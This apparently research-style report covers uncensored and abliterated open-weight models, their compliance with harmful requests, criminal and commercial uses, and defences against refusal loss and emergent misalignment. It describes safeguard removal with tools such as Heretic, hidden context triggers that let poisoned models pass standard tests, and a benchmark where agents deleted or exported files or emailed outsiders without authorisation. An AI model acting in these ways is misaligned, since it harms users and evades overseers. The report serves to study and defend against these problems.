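It is less clear how many people use the copies. In Sokhansanj's data, models with a compression label made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. However, the largest redistributor alone had 21.5% of downloads in the same data. The labels are probably unreliable, since Sokhansanj had to count every unlabeled repository as uncompressed.

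10a Labs' counts are also uncertain, because GPT-5 sorted the candidates into originals, copies and false alarms in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand. The proportions are more reliable than the exact totals.

### What stripped models will answer

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, with 43 million recorded downloads in total. For comparison, one popular unmodified Qwen model had 38 million. He gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

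The modified and unmodified groups contained different models, so this was not a before-and-after comparison, and one poorly safeguarded DeepSeek model, which complied with 39% of requests, raised the unmodified average. But the gap between the groups is far too wide for the difference in models to explain. Unmodified models complied with almost no requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, while modified models complied with more than 75%. The gap was smallest on prompts that invited prejudice. Model size made no consistent difference. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so malfunction does not explain why they refused less.

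Alice, an AI security company that worked with the Financial Times, tested six models before and after using Heretic to remove their refusals. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that Alice gave each version 110 prompts about weapons, malware, child exploitation and similar subjects, and that the modified versions answered 96% to 100% of them. One model went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt, which suggests that strong refusal training provides little resistance to this kind of edit. Alice sells protection against such risks, and its figures are higher than the 68% that Lin and colleagues measured for abliterated models. Different prompts, better tools and different scoring methods could each explain part of the gap.

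Google, whose Gemma 3 was among the models in the Financial Times test, replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

These rates should be compared with those of models with intact safeguards, which also comply with many harmful requests on some subjects. For its first Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026). Two of the models were community builds with their safeguards stripped out, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a wish to cause harm. Someone willing to lie could therefore get considerable help from models with intact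 safeguards. Stripped models comply more reliably and offer privacy, since no company sees the questions.

A model's size may still offer some protection against abliteration. Hadley notes that the technique becomes harder as models grow and can degrade the largest ones, but researchers have now removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

### Why people make them

Many makers start from the ordinary complaint that models decline harmless requests. This over-refusal is an obstacle in some kinds of work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) looked at models that translate and summarise criminal cases, where the material is often violent or sexual. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence, but the abliterated version kept them. Abliteration also reduced over-refusal to zero on a separate test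 of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

Compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 14.5% to 55.5%. The court has no use for that increase, but it is hard to reduce unwanted refusals this way without also reducing wanted ones. *There Is More to Refusal* reports much the same trade-off from steering along each of the directions for different kinds of refusal.

Fiction and sex seem to be the most common purposes. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by advertised purpose, and a model could fall under several headings. They found 3,446 for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, against 807 for unrestricted coding, 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medicine and anatomy. Makers who intend their models for fraud might not advertise it, so these counts could understate such uses.

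Security testers have a stronger professional case for using uncensored models, because they need to write the attacks they defend against. Even Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, grants this in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. The report also mentions police forces that might use a stripped model to simulate terrorist attacks.

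Privacy is a good reason to run a model locally, but an unmodified open-weight model is just as private as one with its refusals removed. Privacy is a reason to remove refusals only when combined with another need. For instance, a lawyer with a confidential assault case can't send the file to a company's server and can't use a local model that refuses to process it.

Weidmann objects to the refusals on political grounds. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He regards a model as a tool, much like a search engine, that criminals will use along with everyone else. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power will become permanent. His argument is strongest where refusals reflect a company's own caution or politics. It is weaker for nerve agents, where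 hardly anyone objects to the refusal. Heretic does not distinguish between these two kinds of refusal.

### Hostile variants and criminal services

Training a hostile variant on malicious code can give it skills its parent lacked, whereas abliteration only makes accessible the skills the parent already had. Lin and colleagues linked 454 models to harmful training data. Much of that data was sexual, so considerably fewer models must have been trained for crime. Some of the models for offensive cybersecurity came from companies that openly sell them for testing.

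Criminal services often don't need a hostile variant. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals on underground forums, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open model that had no refusals to remove. On three such forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT. On another cybercrime forum, Alice found someone recommending Heretic to a user who wanted to automate scam calls.

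Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 applications on the open web ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. Some of the role-play that uncensored models produce depicts the sexual abuse of children.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The others were mostly general chatbots, security tools and programs for processing documents, and could be used for good or bad purposes.

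The 25% figure refers to applications, not to the share of models that are hostile. 10a Labs found that the malicious security tools were conventional programs built on ordinary uncensored models. Their developers had supplied the hostile purpose through written instructions, connections to other software and the design of the interface. Malware authors can therefore use the same model files that hobbyists upload. A single family of general-purpose uncensored models underlies 30% of all the applications.

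The growth in applications also came before Heretic's. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with the rise beginning in mid-2025. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention. Ollama is a program that downloads and runs models on a home computer with a single command. Programmers seem to have responded more to convenience than to the number of uncensored models available.

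Evidence of violent use is thinner. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks that used AI as an assistant, but Hadley doesn't say how many involved a stripped model. He argues that such models suit terrorists because they are cheap, simple and hard to observe. Glazzard and colleagues had argued in the same journal that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they do. The two views are compatible, and the cases so far don't show how much stripped models help terrorists.

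### Uncensored models as a service

Few individuals own the hardware needed to run the largest models, so companies now rent out access. Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned a well-known producer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. According to 10a Labs, community accounts then made 73 further copies of it, so a commercial product circulates alongside hobbyists' models.

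Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, offers models that don't refuse requests as its main product. In September 2026 it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which helped write the risk framework discussed earlier. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the likely customers as developers frustrated by excessive refusals, particularly after Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and security. The company says its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

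One of Abliteration.ai's founders justifies the service as a way for defenders to "move as fast as possible" by reproducing what attackers do. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company offers customers an optional moderation layer and is working on ways to prevent violence, but has no robust identity checks yet. Without them, it can't tell defenders from attackers, so whether the service helps defenders depends on who signs up.

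Hosting restores the oversight that was lost when the weights were released, but gives it to the host instead of the original developer. A customer who dislikes the host's limits can still download an uncensored model.

### Compliance, or something broader?

Abliteration.ai tells customers that it removes the refusal mechanism and leaves everything else alone. If so, an abliterated model would help a poisoner but still give a patient sound advice about a headache. A direct test would ask the same model innocent questions before and after abliteration, as Betley and colleagues did for fine-tuning on insecure code, but researchers have mostly tested this indirectly.

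Some evidence suggests that removing a model's refusals changes little else about its behaviour. In what they called preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in the models' personality outside refusals. If Zhao and colleagues are right that recognising harm and declining to help are separate, a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm. Betley and colleagues' jailbroken model also fits this view, since it helped with harmful requests but seldom gave sinister answers to innocent ones.

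Scores do fall on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. They fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues edited, and by 7.1 points in the criminal-court study. This may mean removing refusal makes models slightly less truthful. But the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what refusal training covers, and the drop could come from those.

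In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested abliterated models on a task unrelated to refusal. He gave the original and abliterated versions of one Gemma model and one Qwen model the same weekly briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies, and had them bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. The models made 21,600 decisions in all and never refused. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions.

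The edited models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, which counts against the simple explanation that removing refusals makes a model reckless. The paper is a single author's draft. It covers 18 weeks of a mostly rising market and two models, both of which had their refusals removed by the same producer. It is still good evidence that the edit changes more than refusals, but optimism about shares is very different from wanting to harm anyone.

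*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested behaviour closer to misconduct. The researchers had models act as office assistants whose only job was to summarise and log internal documents, some of which revealed wrongdoing such as the distribution of expired medicines. They counted a run as misaligned if the model deleted, altered or exported files, or emailed outsiders such as regulators or journalists. They compared four original models with uncensored versions, and the table gives the results for the documents that revealed wrongdoing.

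| Model | Misaligned, original | Misaligned, uncensored | Emailed outsiders, original | Emailed outsiders, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 57.8% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 84.1% | 65.3% | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-8B | 61.6% | 86.3% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-Coder | 52.5% | 64.1% | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Misalignment fell in two models and rose in the other two. With the innocent documents included, it fell in three and rose only in Llama. The steep drop in emails to outsiders is easier to explain, because training a model to refuse may also teach it to act on apparent wrongdoing. Whether an unauthorised report to a medicines regulator counts as misconduct depends on whose interests one puts first. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of abliteration because, according to 10a Labs, the producer of at least one of the uncensored models had also fine-tuned it.

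Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that stripped models can have a "bubbly persona" that congratulates users on their plans to build a bomb. This could be a new trait, but it could equally be the eager manner that developers give most chat models, now applied to requests the models used to refuse. Either would be equally dangerous for an isolated and angry user.

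The evidence so far suggests that abliteration mainly makes models more compliant, with side effects that vary by model. This is not settled, however, because the version of GPT-4o without refusal training recommended suicide to people who had asked for everyday help.

Training on malicious data carries a more obvious risk, though the form of the data probably matters. The insecure code that caused broad misconduct in Betley and colleagues' experiment showed an assistant harming a user who trusted it. A criminal's training set is more likely to show an assistant helping a user who means harm, because the customer wants a tool that works for him. If so, many hostile variants would be dangerous to everyone except their owners. Lin and colleagues measured what such models write on request, but not how they treat someone who asks an ordinary question, such as one about a headache.

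## Training guidance and documentation

The clinic never wanted a model with weaker refusals, so good advice at the right moment might have prevented the accident. That would have required the developer to write the advice, the clinic to read and follow it, and the advice to work.

### What developers tell people who fine-tune

OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or train them directly for harm, after which OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns developers and enterprises that they may need extra safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted models. The first warning is about people like the hobbyist, while the second could reach the clinic but concerns the missing protections around the model, not what fine-tuning does to the weights.

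Meta gives longer advice on the resources page of its *Developer Use Guide*, which sets out three steps for fine-tuning a model for safety. The steps are to prepare the data, with clear instructions for the people who label it; to train the model, starting from Meta's recipe; and to test it on public benchmarks. Meta also recommends several filters and suggests that makers write their own model card, the document that describes a model on its download page. Meta does not mention safety drift or emergent misalignment on the resources page. It presents safety there as something a maker adds by fine-tuning, without explaining that fine-tuning for another purpose can remove it.

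Google's *Safety tuning*, part of its advice to users of open models such as Gemma, comes closer. It calls tuning for safety "delicate and challenging" and warns that an over-tuned model can lose other capabilities. The clinic has the opposite problem, since it tuned for a capability and lost safety. In a 2024 version of the page, Google advised most makers to start from an instruction-tuned model to benefit from its basic safety tuning. This is sensible, but a maker could easily assume that the safety tuning will survive further training. Experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues show that it often doesn't.

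A more useful warning could be very short. It would explain that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. People who fine-tune the model should therefore compare its refusals before and after training, and they should not train it on machine-written advice that nobody has checked.

### Reading it and following it

About 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, and the median card was 238 words long. A derivative's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to contain more text from templates and automatic tools. Someone who fine-tunes a derivative will probably look at that derivative's page first, so they may never see a warning in the original developer's card. These figures cover all kinds of models and don't measure how many people read the cards.

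Makers also get instructions from the companies whose tools they use. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer Fine-tuning Guide*, for a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, opens by describing how much faster its software trains the model and how much less memory it uses. NVIDIA, which hosts the same model, advises testing fine-tuned models further with data specific to the intended use. The clinic would follow this advice by testing its model on more letters, but the letters were already fine.

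Makers of derivatives may weaken a model's refusals by accident even when they follow the developer's instructions. Qi and colleagues saw this happen at Llama-2's officially recommended settings. This suggests that developers could prevent more accidents by changing the training recipe than by adding a warning to it, since many makers will keep the recipe's settings and example data, including those who skip the explanation.

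How many makers would adopt safer methods is unknown. The studies below measured what happens when researchers apply the methods themselves.

### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open-weight models (4 to 671 billion weights) on insecure code and another copy on secure code. They then had every copy complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model grade the completions. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

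Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both of two training runs with different random seeds. Three more showed it in one run. Larger models tended to be more severely affected. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size is a third-party estimate.

The correlation should not reassure someone with a small model. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that it may depend on the few largest models, and when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned.

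The researchers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training to see when the code-trained models became misaligned. In each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they identified the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than its twin trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the model had learned at least 90% of the task in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two, for an average of 93%.

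The 93% was measured on writing insecure code, which no one acting in good faith wants a model to learn, so it doesn't show what a clinic would lose by stopping early. A clinic would also find the method hard to reproduce, because it has no clean version of its own dataset to compare against. Grading 720 answers from each of eight checkpoints in both training runs would take 11,520 grades, and a difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real.

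Early stopping failed in the medical experiments, which are closer to the clinic's situation. Misalignment appeared on average about 39% of the way through training, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

A lower learning rate makes each change to the weights smaller. It is much easier to recommend because it is a single setting. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they trained it at 3% of the default rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps generally made safety drift worse, so smaller ones may help with both problems.

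### Penalties and extra examples

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five defences that change the training process. It is aimed at companies that let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers, where the company can apply a defence to all fine-tuning. With open weights, whoever fine-tunes the model has to choose to use the defence.

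One method, the KL penalty, makes it costly for the model to drift from the original:

L = L_task + λ D(θ, θ₀)

Here D measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. A related method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal activity. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to that activity during training, so that training is less likely to shift the weights in that direction.

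The remaining two methods change the data. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to misbehave in every training example and removes it after training. Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless examples, here equal to 5% of the original data.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions after training Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad advice, followed by scores on three harmless tasks. The algebra task redefined the usual operators, and the Faroese task involved answering questions about a text. The mathematics task used a smaller Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

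| Method | Misaligned, medical data | Misaligned, security data | Algebra | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 20.2% | 24.4% | 29.4% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.2% | 1.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
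| Interleaving, random examples | 4.4% | 1.4% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.5% | 1.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones show that these methods can hurt task performance. Under the KL penalty, the model learned none of the redefined algebra, because the original model had assigned the right answers very low probability. Preventive steering left the mathematics model well below the 66.3% it had scored before any training.

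Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data. A malicious speaker would be unlikely to give such answers, so training on them penalises a change of character, which training on the clinic's notes alone does not. To find the most useful examples, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained several misaligned models and picked answers to which those models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. A clinic is unlikely to do this, but a developer could do it once and publish the selected examples with the weights.

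Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed them because the refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Removing them may be right for preventing emergent misalignment, but a maker worried about safety drift would probably want to keep some.

Even with the best-performing method, which mixes selected examples into the training data, a model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about the same as with no defence. Kaczér and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because it shows that the extra examples do not stop the model from learning its task. But a clinic that unknowingly trained on bad advice would get a model that often gave misaligned medical answers, even though it behaved well on almost everything else.

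### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example of inoculation prompting in their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals.

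If the instruction already asks for Spanish, the model is likely to answer in Spanish, so training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general.

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment when they used it on three datasets that cause it. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third listed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A matching list of popular tastes caused no misalignment. The result for odd tastes shows that harmless-looking data can occasionally cause emergent misalignment too.

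The instruction has to describe the problem. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them failed. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out an unwanted trait before training, the better it suppressed that trait afterward. A maker could therefore compare instructions before paying for a training run.

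A clinic that knew its notes contained bad advice would delete the advice, so putting "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in front of the notes is more useful as a general precaution. Kaczér and colleagues found no downside on their harmless tasks, but the benefit was modest in their 7-billion-parameter model. A hospital manager may also be reluctant to add that prompt to 20,000 consultation notes.

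A gentler version of the same idea is to state a harmless purpose, as Betley and colleagues' security-class dataset did. Models trained on it did not seem to become misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined that dataset in *Conditional misalignment* and found that the misalignment had partly been hidden. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, while GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

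The same pattern appeared with mixed data. GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation seemed aligned on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its reply as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

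Inoculated models had unexpected triggers too. Researchers inoculated models against a hidden Hitler persona by instructing them to adopt an unexpected character, but the persona came back in some of them when they were told never to adopt such a character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains this by finding that prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the original instruction produced.

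A clinic's patients will ask about the same subjects, in the same format, as the training data, so everyday use would recreate the conditions that bring back the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods can be worthwhile if makers don't treat a clean result on a standard test as proof of safety, because the methods also reduce misalignment when a trigger is present.

Developers could do some of this work themselves. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers built the inoculation into an earlier stage of training, before fine-tuning the model on risky advice. This reduced misalignment on questions outside the training subject from 41% to 17%. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those questions and better on questions close to the training data.

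### How many answers to check

Since no method is fully reliable, a guide should also explain how to test the result. Suppose 2% of a derivative's answers to innocent questions are misaligned, and the clinic reads 50 of them. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being misaligned, the probability that all 50 look fine is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the clinic would miss the problem more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, it needs 149 answers, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Rarer faults require more answers: after Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o with 10,000 good examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing one would take about 730 answers.

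This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 2% average arises because one question in five gets a bad answer 10% of the time and the other four never do. If the clinic picks one question at random and samples it 149 times, it will miss the fault about 80% of the time, because it will usually pick a safe question. Real models also vary by question. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o, training on insecure code instead of secure code lowered the alignment score by 32 points when they asked the model for its wish, but by only 2 when a user complained about her husband. Asking many different questions is therefore better than sampling many answers to a few, and some questions should use the clinic's own instructions and format.

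A single bad answer doesn't prove much either. Even the GPT-4o model trained on secure code gave answers graded as misaligned 0.2% of the time. At that rate, about a quarter of tests with 149 answers would include at least one misaligned answer, so the clinic should ask the original model the same questions and compare the results.

An evaluation of a fine-tuned model should test harmful requests separately from other prompts. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the version fine-tuned on secure code, so a test of refusals alone would have missed nearly all of the insecure-code model's misalignment.

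### What the hobbyist learns from a warning

All of this advice depends on a maker who wants to keep the refusals, so it does nothing to stop the hobbyist.

Some researchers worry that detailed warnings could do harm. Zhang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "an easy path for bad actors" to broadly misalign a model. Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs could show attackers which data and settings are most effective.

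Publishing training guidance seems to add negligible risk from people who only want to remove refusals. Heretic already does this in minutes, and its users don't need to know why it works. Criminals also have little reason to want emergent misalignment, since the model may give them harmful or deceptive answers.

The objection is stronger when applied to someone who wants to sabotage other people's models. That person could learn from Dubiński and colleagues' results that a dataset with only 5% insecure code can produce a model that passes the standard tests and misbehaves in the right context. But makers need to know this too, or they will keep trusting those tests. A developer can reduce the risk by leaving out instructions for making such a dataset. The clinic needs to know that it should test the model in its own format and check where its training data came from, and it can do both without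 a working example of a poisoned dataset.

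## Safety classifiers, data screening and repair tools

A developer can ship software alongside the weights, as well as advice. The clinic would first use a classifier to screen its notes before training, then a tool to steer the training, then a patch to restore refusals lost in training, and finally a filter on the finished model's answers.

### Screening the training data

Three large developers publish safety classifiers that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that labels a user's message or a model's reply as safe or unsafe and names the category of any harm, such as violent crime or sexual content. Google's ShieldGemma estimates how likely a text is to break a rule on sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech or harassment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks a text against a policy written in ordinary language by whoever runs it, instead of a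 fixed list of harms.

Developers built safety classifiers to check conversations, but someone making a derivative can also run them over a training set and delete whatever they flag. That should catch a downloaded dataset full of bomb recipes. Safety drift is harder to prevent this way, because it can result from training on data that contains nothing to flag.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard over several fine-tuning datasets, including one they built for the experiment from harmless requests with harmless answers. They trained three small models on each dataset. An automated judge then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

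| Training data | Llama Guard flags | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 100% | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Assembled harmless set | 0.0% | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Examples that train obedience | 5.0% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The dataset with no flagged examples did far more damage than the one with 5% flagged. It had none partly because the researchers had already discarded everything that another classifier, WildGuard, labeled harmful. The experiment shows that a dataset can do damage even when an audit flags nothing, but it doesn't show how often such data turns up by accident.

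The classifier checks a text's content, but the damage depends on how the model would have responded to the same request before training. Cautious models refuse some harmless questions. If a dataset gives good answers to many of these questions, training on it teaches the model to answer instead of refusing, and the model can then start answering harmful questions too. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the requests in the assembled set before training and 1.9% afterwards.

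A clinic's notes may well contain questions that the model would refuse, such as ones about overdoses or opioids. Before fine-tuning, the clinic could ask the model its training questions and count the refusals, which no content classifier does. A high count would warn that fine-tuning might weaken refusals more broadly, but it wouldn't prove this, because a model sometimes learns a narrow exception and keeps refusing everything else.

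### Persona vectors

Screening can also use the model that the maker is about to train. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and hallucination (inventing facts). To find one, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes, researchers prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and compare its internal activity in the two cases. In its simplest form, the vector is the difference between two averages:

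v = mean(a | trait shown) − mean(a | trait suppressed)

where a is the model's internal state at one layer. This is much the same recipe that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, with contrasting answers in place of contrasting questions.

To score a training example with question x and answer y, the maker lets the untouched model write its own answer, y′, and measures how far apart the two answers lie along the vector:

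score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A high score on the evil vector means the training answer is more "evil" than y′, the answer the model would have written. The comparison with y′ matters because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes the model very little.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this persona score on four datasets of strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, each mixed half and half with benign examples. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining Qwen2.5-7B on the rest substantially lowered the model's evil rating, while training on only the top-ranked examples raised it. A slower method that also traces how each example would change the weights did best on every dataset, but the persona score was often about as good as the established alternatives.

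It is also fast, scoring 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, against 1,170 for the slower method. At that speed, 20,000 consultation notes would take about 47 minutes. Probably far fewer than half of the clinic's notes are bad examples, though, which makes the bad ones harder to find. The maker also has to decide in advance which trait to look for, and the evil vector would not obviously react to polite, correct answers that weaken the model's refusals.

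### Preventative steering

A maker who can't or won't delete data can use the same vector during training. The maker adds the vector, multiplied by a strength c, to the model's internal state at every training step and removes it when training ends. If the data pushes the model towards flattery, the added vector already supplies it, much as the written instruction does in inoculation prompting, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, this steering almost eliminated emergent misalignment but badly damaged a model learning mathematics.

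Subtracting an evil vector during training can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the persona direction during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. A random vector of the same size lowered it. The result fits the reasoning behind preventative steering, which adds the vector during training. With subtraction, the weights would have to shift further towards the persona to fit the data, and that shift would remain once the subtraction stopped. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single training run per condition.

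Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how it affects refusals. They trained three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination and raised the steering strength c from 0 to 3. Without steering, the trained models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait, compared with 4% to 34% for the original models.

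| Model | Sycophancy at c = 3 | Hallucination at c = 3 | Harmful compliance, hallucination data, c = 0 | Harmful compliance, hallucination data, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits, and it barely reduced hallucination in Llama. When aimed at hallucination, it affected refusals much more than hallucination itself. Most of the improvement in refusals came at low steering strengths, when the models still hallucinated almost as much as before. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. If so, training on confidently invented facts can also weaken a model's refusals, a danger the dataset's maker would be unlikely to look for.

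With the sycophancy data, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen, steering raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one benchmark but lowered the harmfulness score from 67% to 61% on another. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a maker who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety.

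### Repair after training

A clinic that discovers the damage after training may not have to start again. The patch in *Safety Direction Adapter* is abliteration in reverse. Its inventors, Han and Takahashi, compute a refusal direction v, of length 1, from the original chat model, much as Arditi and colleagues did, and then strengthen it in the derivative's weights:

W′ = W + λ v (vᵀW)

Setting λ to −1 would give abliteration. For small models, the main version of the adapter uses λ = 0.2 and a separate direction v for each layer. Computing the directions took a minute or two on one graphics processor. The adapter file fits any derivative of the same base model, so the original developer could publish one with each release.

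Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on eight public relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B chat model, some of them deliberately unsafe. On a scale where 100 means that a model handles every harmful request safely, the chat model scored 55.8 and its relatives averaged 50.9. The adapter raised the relatives' average to 59.3, above the chat model's score.

Much of the average loss comes from one model in the group, the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat model. It scored 17.5 points below the chat model, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. The repair also made the models slightly less willing to answer harmless requests, by 2.1 points. Three of the eight models scored worse overall when the researchers averaged safety, cyber-misuse, willingness to answer and general ability.

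The trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests was less favourable in larger models. Four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 1.3 points on safety and lost 4.4 on harmless requests. Four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen gained 5.6 and lost 7.6. All of these figures come from a vote among three automated judges, which all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Using only one judge could turn a safety gain into a loss, so the 8.5 points are better evidence that the patch helps than of how much it helps.

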